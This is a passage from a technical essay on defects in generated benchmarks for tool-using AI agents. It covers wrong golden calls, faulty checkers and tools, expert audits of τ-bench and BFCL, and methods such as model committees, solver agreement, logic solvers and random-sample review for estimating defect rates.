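The change in customers and records accounts for much of the fall. In the airline and retail domains, two agents' success rates were 36% to 55% lower on the harder versions than on the basic ones, although the golden calls were identical. GPT-5.2's versions lowered success rates by only 16% to 37%, so Keren and colleagues chose Gemini-3-Pro to write the final ones. This choice again favored tasks that agents fail, and the comparison does not show whether Gemini-3-Pro's versions also contained more defects.

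In the basic version of one airline task, the customer gives both reservation numbers and asks for a $50 certificate for a delay. In the harder version, he refuses to give the numbers, insists on paying with a card that isn't in his profile, claims a membership level he doesn't have and demands $150. An agent that handles the harder version well is more robust, but a benchmark full of such customers is a poor guide to how an agent would serve ordinary ones.

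Some of the fall may also come from testing a wider range of work. Keren and colleagues sampled 2,000 sequences of tool names for each domain, grouped similar ones and built a task from a typical member of each group. The 50 new airline tasks all have different sequences of golden calls, compared with 30 distinct sequences in the original 50. The number of distinct pairs of consecutive tools rose from 20 to 133. Part of this increase comes from longer sequences, but the share of short runs of tools that were distinct also rose, by up to 111% across the three domains. An agent that did well on the old tasks may never have faced many of these combinations.

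Reporting scores for the basic and harder versions side by side would make such results easier to interpret. The AppWorld experiment did this. DeepSeek-3.1 passed 84% of the basic generated tasks and 42% of a sample of 24 official tasks, so the basic tasks were much easier for this agent. It passed 54% of the hardened tasks, which was 30 points lower than its score on the basic versions but still 12 points higher than its score on the official sample.

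## Checking whether the request and the expected outcome agree

A pass rate measures how often a model reaches the expected outcome, but not whether the request and the rules require that outcome. To check this, a builder has to compare the outcome with the request and the rules directly, using language models, logic programs or people.

### Defects that pass all three filters

Each version of Dana's task below is defective, yet the golden calls run without an error, a solver would probably pass at least one of eight attempts, and an agent that does nothing fails.

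- Dana also asks what her other orders cost. The generator adds up all her orders, including the lamp, and requires that total. Solvers that make the same mistake pass.
- Dana has two cards and asks for a refund to "my card". The checker accepts only the Visa.
- The order has shipped, but `cancel_order` doesn't check the status and the golden calls cancel the order anyway.
- The checker looks only at order 5117 and its refund. An agent that also cancels Dana's order for a desk chair passes.

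The 97 defective tasks that survived ToolGate's filtering probably belong with the first example, since the same model wrote and solved them. The audit of SWE-Gym, the collection of tasks from GitHub, also found unfair tests in many tasks that the solver sometimes passed.

A deliberately wrong solution, such as the golden calls plus a call that cancels the chair, would expose the fourth defect. Comparing whole databases would also catch the cancelled chair, but not effects the database doesn't record, such as a second email to the customer.

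### Comparing checkers with experts

Vaghasiya and colleagues measured how often checkers reach the wrong verdict. For their audit, published in July 2026, they collected one attempt at each of 496 tasks from four tool-calling benchmarks. Experts read the full record of each attempt and judged whether it had succeeded. They disagreed with the checker on 92 attempts (18.5%):

| Benchmark | Main method of scoring | Attempts | Disagreements |
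|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Final database and statements about the attempt | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | A model compares the answer with expected claims | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 (Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard) | Calls and the state of a simulator | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | A model judges the attempt | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

The review took 89 hours of expert time, or about 10.8 minutes per task. If all three experts read every record, each spent less than four minutes per record on average, so they may have missed some errors.

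These rates don't measure the share of defective tasks, because the single attempt may not run into a defect, and an unreliable judge can give a wrong verdict on a sound task. LiveMCPBench normally has a model write new scoring criteria for every run. In 23 runs with the same setup, its scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, although some of that variation came from the agent.

The audit also doesn't estimate how often generated tasks are defective, because not all four benchmarks are model-written. The retail tasks in τ²-Bench, for example, come from the mostly hand-written τ-bench.

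Wrong verdicts can partly cancel out in a benchmark's score. On τ²-Bench, the checker rejected eight attempts that the experts accepted, and accepted three that the experts rejected. In one of those three, Task 10, the agent transferred a customer instead of returning two orders. The 11 wrong verdicts therefore lowered the agent's score by only five tasks, or 4.5 percentage points.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also present their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, so they have an interest in showing that the existing ones are unreliable. In Tool-Veritas, a program first checks that the required changes happened. A language model then judges qualities such as communication, but it can't overrule a failed check. Experts agreed with 401 of Tool-Veritas's 420 verdicts (95.5%). It rejected 19 of the 365 attempts that they judged successful and accepted none of the 55 they judged unsuccessful. The tasks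 and most of the agents differ from those in the audit, so the scoring method alone may not explain the higher agreement.

### A correct answer of $708

The audit's clearest false negative is Task 7 of τ²-Bench. A customer asks to cancel two flight reservations, XEHM4B and 59XX6W, and wants to know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remain, one costing $402 and the other $306. The agent told the customer that they cost

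$402 + $306 = $708

The agent also made all five expected tool calls, and the final database matched the target. The checker rejected the attempt because the agent's final response did not contain "1628". The expected $1,628 included reservations the customer was cancelling.

This example is evidently an airline task, although Vaghasiya and colleagues list it under τ²-Bench Retail. It concerns flights, and reservation XEHM4B also appears in Cuadron and colleagues' corrections to the airline tasks in τ-bench. Either some of the 112 audited tasks were not from the retail domain, or this example was not one of the 112.

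That correction suggests Task 7 may have a second defect. The original golden calls upgraded XEHM4B to economy before cancelling it, but Cuadron and colleagues concluded that the policy required business class. If Task 7 kept the original upgrade, the agent had to break a rule to match the golden calls, and the experts who passed the task either missed this or read the policy differently.

The three filters could easily keep Task 7, because the golden calls run and an agent would pass if it happened to mention both the total for all the reservations and the total for the remaining ones. To catch the wrong total, a builder could have a second model work out the answer from the request and the database, without showing it the expected text. If that model answered $708, the builder would know to check the task.

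### Known problems in half of a benchmark

Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, part of the university's HAL leaderboard, states that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems in their grading or specification. For example, some answer keys have the wrong passenger details, and others cancel flights that the policy forbids agents to cancel. The best agent scored 58.8% on all 50 tasks, while the best score on the 26 tasks kept in HAL's clean version was 83.1%.

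The 13 agents on each leaderboard average 44.4% on the full set and 62.0% on the clean set. If they are the same agents and the attempts were similar, those averages imply that the agents passed about 25% of their attempts at the 24 problem tasks. At that rate, they must have passed some attempts at six or more of the 24, so a filter that deletes only unsolved tasks would have kept those tasks.

Princeton's count is probably not independent of the work by Cuadron and colleagues. The leaderboard links to their paper, whose appendix lists corrections to exactly 24 airline tasks.

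### What τ-bench Verified changed

Deleting 24 tasks leaves so few that each one is worth almost four percentage points. Cuadron and colleagues instead repaired the tasks and released the result as τ-bench Verified. They added missing details to requests and list corrections to the expected actions in 24 airline and 18 retail tasks. Some examples are:

| Fault | Original golden calls | Correction |
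|---|---|---|
| Wrong charge | Charge for two checked bags | Add the same bags free of charge |
| Wrong passengers | Book for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson | Book for Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson |
| Missing action | Do nothing | Book a new ticket, because changing the old one costs more than the customer will pay |
| Action taken too early | Return three items, then transfer the customer to a human | Only transfer the customer |
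| One of two right answers | Cancel an order with the reason "ordered by mistake" | Also accept "no longer needed" |

Some of the listed corrections should have little or no effect on scores. One lets an agent cancel two orders in either sequence, which a checker that compares final databases should already allow. Another removes an unnecessary calculation.

Other corrections are debatable. In one airline task, the customer claims that someone already approved a cancellation by phone. The original golden calls only look up the reservation, while the corrected ones cancel it. A reader could reasonably think the agent shouldn't rely on the customer's word.

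The corrections also changed which tasks an agent can pass by doing nothing. Four airline tasks no longer require a change to the database, and four others now do.

All three models that Cuadron and colleagues tested scored higher on the corrected tasks. The gains on airline tasks ranged from 9 to 34 points. On retail tasks, Qwen3-Thinking rose from 64.3% to 66.9%, GPT-5 from 77.1% to 81.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 73.3% to 82.3%. These gains don't prove that every correction was right, since adding details to a request can also make a valid task easier.

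### Comparing the remedies

People reviewed every task in τ-bench, but a generator can produce thousands. The table compares the main options for checking them:

| Remedy | Catches best | Often misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by a model | Impossible or contrived requests | Wrong expected outcomes | A few model calls per task |
| Votes by several models | Defects that most of the models notice | Mistakes the models share | Several model calls per task |
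| Agreement between solvers | Requests that lead to different actions | Mistakes the solvers share | Several attempts per task, and the loss of hard tasks |
| Logical validation | Checks that conflict with written rules | Rules that the models misread | A formal version of the rules, and the loss of unresolved tasks |
| Audit and repair by agents | Faulty tools, golden calls and checkers | Defects outside the agents' instructions | Many model calls, plus review of the repairs |
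| Review by experts | Many kinds of defect | Faults that only running the code exposes | About 11 minutes per task in the July audit |

### Ratings and votes by models

The simplest remedy is to rate each task. For *MCP-Bench*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) generated tasks for 250 tools on 28 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. They scored each task out of ten for whether the available tools could complete it and whether a real user would want it done. A task needed at least 9 for solvability and at least 5 for usefulness. People also inspected the tasks, and the final benchmark has 104. The paper's description of the filter does not include the number of tasks removed.

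The rating comes before the last step of generation, in which a model rewrites each task to sound more natural and removes tool names and explicit steps. That rewrite could introduce ambiguity, for instance by turning "refund it to my Visa" into "refund it to my card". Wang, Chang and colleagues reduce this risk in calculations and similar tasks by keeping all the numbers. Rating the request again after the rewrite would check for ambiguity more directly.

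A model can also check the golden calls. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports that some golden calls in ConFETTI, a dataset of 506 function-calling conversations, used the wrong function or the wrong values. In each of several rounds, GPT-5 received every conversation with its available functions and current golden calls, and checked whether the calls matched the conversation. This is the right check, but showing the model the existing calls may make it more likely to accept a plausible mistake.

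Using a committee of models reduces the effect of one model's mistakes. Suppose three models each accept 20% of defective tasks and reject 10% of valid ones, independently:

| Rule for keeping a task | Defective tasks kept | Valid tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One model accepts it | 20% | 10% |
| At least two of three accept it | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three accept it | 0.8% | 27.1% |

A majority vote improves both figures. Requiring all three to agree removes nearly every defective task but also more than a quarter of the valid ones. Real committees would catch fewer defects than the table suggests, because models often make the same mistakes.

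### Keeping tasks that solvers agree on

A builder can compare the actions models take instead of asking them to judge the task. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) does this for training tasks. One model writes a request, a list of tools and the golden calls. A solver then attempts the task several times, and the pipeline keeps the task only if the solver's calls consistently match the golden ones. Removing duplicates, checking agreement and selecting for difficulty and variety reduce 10,000 candidates to 2,000.

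The attempts all come from one solver, so they are not independent. The solver and the generator also start as copies of the same model, so they may share mistakes, as in ToolGate.

Filtering by agreement also favours tasks that the solver finds easy. Suppose a builder keeps a task if at least four of eight attempts match the golden calls:

| Task | Chance that one attempt matches | Chance of keeping the task |
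|---|---|---|
| Valid and ordinary | 50% | 64% |
| Valid but hard | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| Ambiguous, with two equally likely readings | 50% | 64% |
| Wrong, but most attempts make the same mistake | 80% | 99% |

In this example, the filter is most likely to keep the task with the wrong answer. Acikgoz and colleagues don't give their threshold, so the effect in their data may be larger or smaller. The problem is smaller for training than for a benchmark, because they choose tasks suited to the solver's current ability.

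Their method also compares the request with the golden calls more directly. While training the generator, they reward it if almost every value in the golden calls also appears in the request. This would favour "refund it to my Visa" over "refund it to my card". In a task with a database, though, the agent should often have to look up a value, so the check would also have to accept values that the tools can return. Otherwise, it would reward the generator for putting those values in the request.

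### Checking rules with a logic solver

Formal logic is well suited to catching golden calls that break a written rule. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks from procedural manuals, such as a company's rules for buying equipment. Each task's checker is a list of checks on the agent's tool calls. A check might require a call, forbid one, or require one call to come before another.

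Applied to Dana's shipped order, the method would work as follows:

1. A language model writes the checks for the task. It mistakenly requires `cancel_order(5117)`.
2. Separately, the model translates the manual into formal rules. One of them allows `cancel_order` only if the order is pending.
3. A logic solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true, searches for a sequence of calls that passes the checks but breaks a rule. Cancelling the shipped order does both.
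4. A language model decides whether the checks or the formal rules are wrong and proposes a repair. The solver then searches again, for up to five rounds.

The solver also looks for sequences that obey the rules and pass every check except one. These can reveal a check that is too strict, such as one that requires `get_order` when `get_customer` provides the same information.

Anand and colleagues generated 703 tasks in six domains, including the three from τ²-Bench, and kept 285 (41%). They set aside tasks with unresolved conflicts without reviewing them, so some of those were probably valid. They kept 71% of the airline tasks but only 26% of those based on a 16,644-word manual on aircraft cabin safety. The manual's length doesn't fully explain the difference, because they also kept just 29% of the tasks based on a short guide to a video game.

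The researchers inspected every task that passed automatic validation and removed 12 of 297, some because a check required an exact string. They found no task in which the checks and the formal rules contained the same mistake. This is encouraging because GPT-5.4 wrote both and could have misread the manual the same way both times.

The solver searches sequences of at most 16 calls, so it can miss conflicts that appear only in longer ones. It would probably also miss a checker that lets the agent cancel Dana's chair as well as her lamp. If the chair order is pending, cancelling it breaks no rule, even though Dana didn't ask for it.

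### Auditing the tools as well as the tasks

The tools can be wrong too. In *EigenData*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a platform from their company, Eigen AI, whose agents generate, audit and repair tool-use data. The agents examined 200 multi-turn tasks from an earlier version of BFCL and found errors affecting 143 (71.5%). Faulty tool code affected 91 tasks, faulty golden calls or scoring affected 82, and faulty tool descriptions 39. Some tasks had more than one kind of error.

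In one task, a driver says it is getting dark and asks for the headlights. The tool accepts "on", "off" and "auto", but a bug makes "auto" turn the lights off. The golden calls use "on", so replaying them succeeds, but an agent that reasonably chooses "auto" fails. To find such a bug, a builder has to test the tool with values that the golden calls don't use.

In another task, a tool's description lists ticket numbers as integers, but the database stores them as text. An agent that follows the description can't close the ticket. The golden call works because it passes text.

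The 71.5% isn't directly comparable with the 20% of wrong verdicts that Vaghasiya and colleagues found on BFCL v4, because a defective task doesn't always produce a wrong verdict. The headlight bug, for example, makes a task defective for every agent but causes a wrong verdict only when an agent chooses "auto". The two audits also examined different versions of the benchmark, and Eigen AI has a commercial interest in finding errors that its platform can fix.

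The platform repairs tool code, tool descriptions and golden calls. It also scores models by comparing final databases and checking important calls and information, instead of matching the calls in each turn. Chen, Qi and colleagues report that the resulting model rankings agree much better with human judgments. Because they changed both the tasks and the scoring, this result doesn't show how much the repairs contributed.

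Checkers also need testing. *Switchcraft* describes a bug that made BFCL's checker reject a call identical to the golden one, because the checker's table of data types had no entry for nested objects. Running the golden calls through the checker would have caught the bug.

Audits can continue after a benchmark's release, when more evidence is available. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes agents that audit Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. One agent gathers a task's specification, records of past attempts and user complaints. Other agents judge the task against a written list of defects, verify the report and propose a repair, which the benchmark's maintainers can review. The separate evidence-gathering step was needed because, in early trials, auditing alone did not reliably detect tasks that had changed over time.

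### Reviewing a random sample

Even if automated checks find many defects, people still need to estimate how many remain. At 10.8 minutes per task, reviewing all 4,063 ToolScale tasks by hand would take about 730 hours. Reviewing a random sample takes much less time, but a small sample leaves the estimate very uncertain.

Suppose experts review 60 randomly chosen tasks from a large finished set and find no defects. If a share *p* of all the tasks is defective, the chance of this result is

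(1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. The review therefore rules out defect rates above roughly 5% at the 95% confidence level, but a benchmark of 1,000 tasks could still have almost 50 defective ones.

If reviewers find no defects in *n* tasks, the upper limit on the defect rate is about 3/*n*. Lowering the limit to 1% requires reviewing about 300 tasks, which takes 54 hours at the same speed, compared with 11 hours for 60 tasks. Anand and colleagues inspected 297 validated tasks and found no shared mistakes, which would put the rate of such mistakes among validated tasks below about 1%, provided the reviewers would have recognised every one.

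If reviewers notice only 80% of defects and find none in 60 tasks, the true defect rate could still be as high as about 6%. If they notice every defect and find three in 60 tasks, the estimated rate is 5%, with an upper limit of about 12%.

The sample has to be random and come from the tasks that remain after filtering. Reviewing tasks that models rarely pass, or on which models disagree, is a better way to find defects to fix, but the share of defects in such a sample isn't a valid estimate of the share in the whole set. If the builder repairs the defects found in a random sample, the estimate still applies to the tasks that nobody reviewed.

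### What a release should report

A reader can't judge a filtered set of tasks from its final size. The release should also say how many tasks each filter removed, which solver the builder used and how many attempts it made, how a do-nothing agent scores, and how many defects an audit found. For an invented set, this could fit in a short table:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks removed, in order | 1,000 generated; 90 failed the replay; 140 had no passes; 30 needed no action by mistake; 740 kept |
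| Reference solver | Exact model version, tools called directly, temperature 1, eight attempts per task, at least one pass required |
| Do-nothing score | 37 of 740 tasks (5%), all of them intended refusals |
| Audited defect rate | 3 defects in 60 randomly chosen final tasks (5%, with an upper limit of 12% at 95% confidence) |

The builder should also say who did the audit and what they looked for. ToolGate's audit, for example, searched for only one kind of defect. Publishing the removed tasks and the reason for each removal would let other researchers check whether the 140 unsolved tasks were broken or just too hard for the solver.
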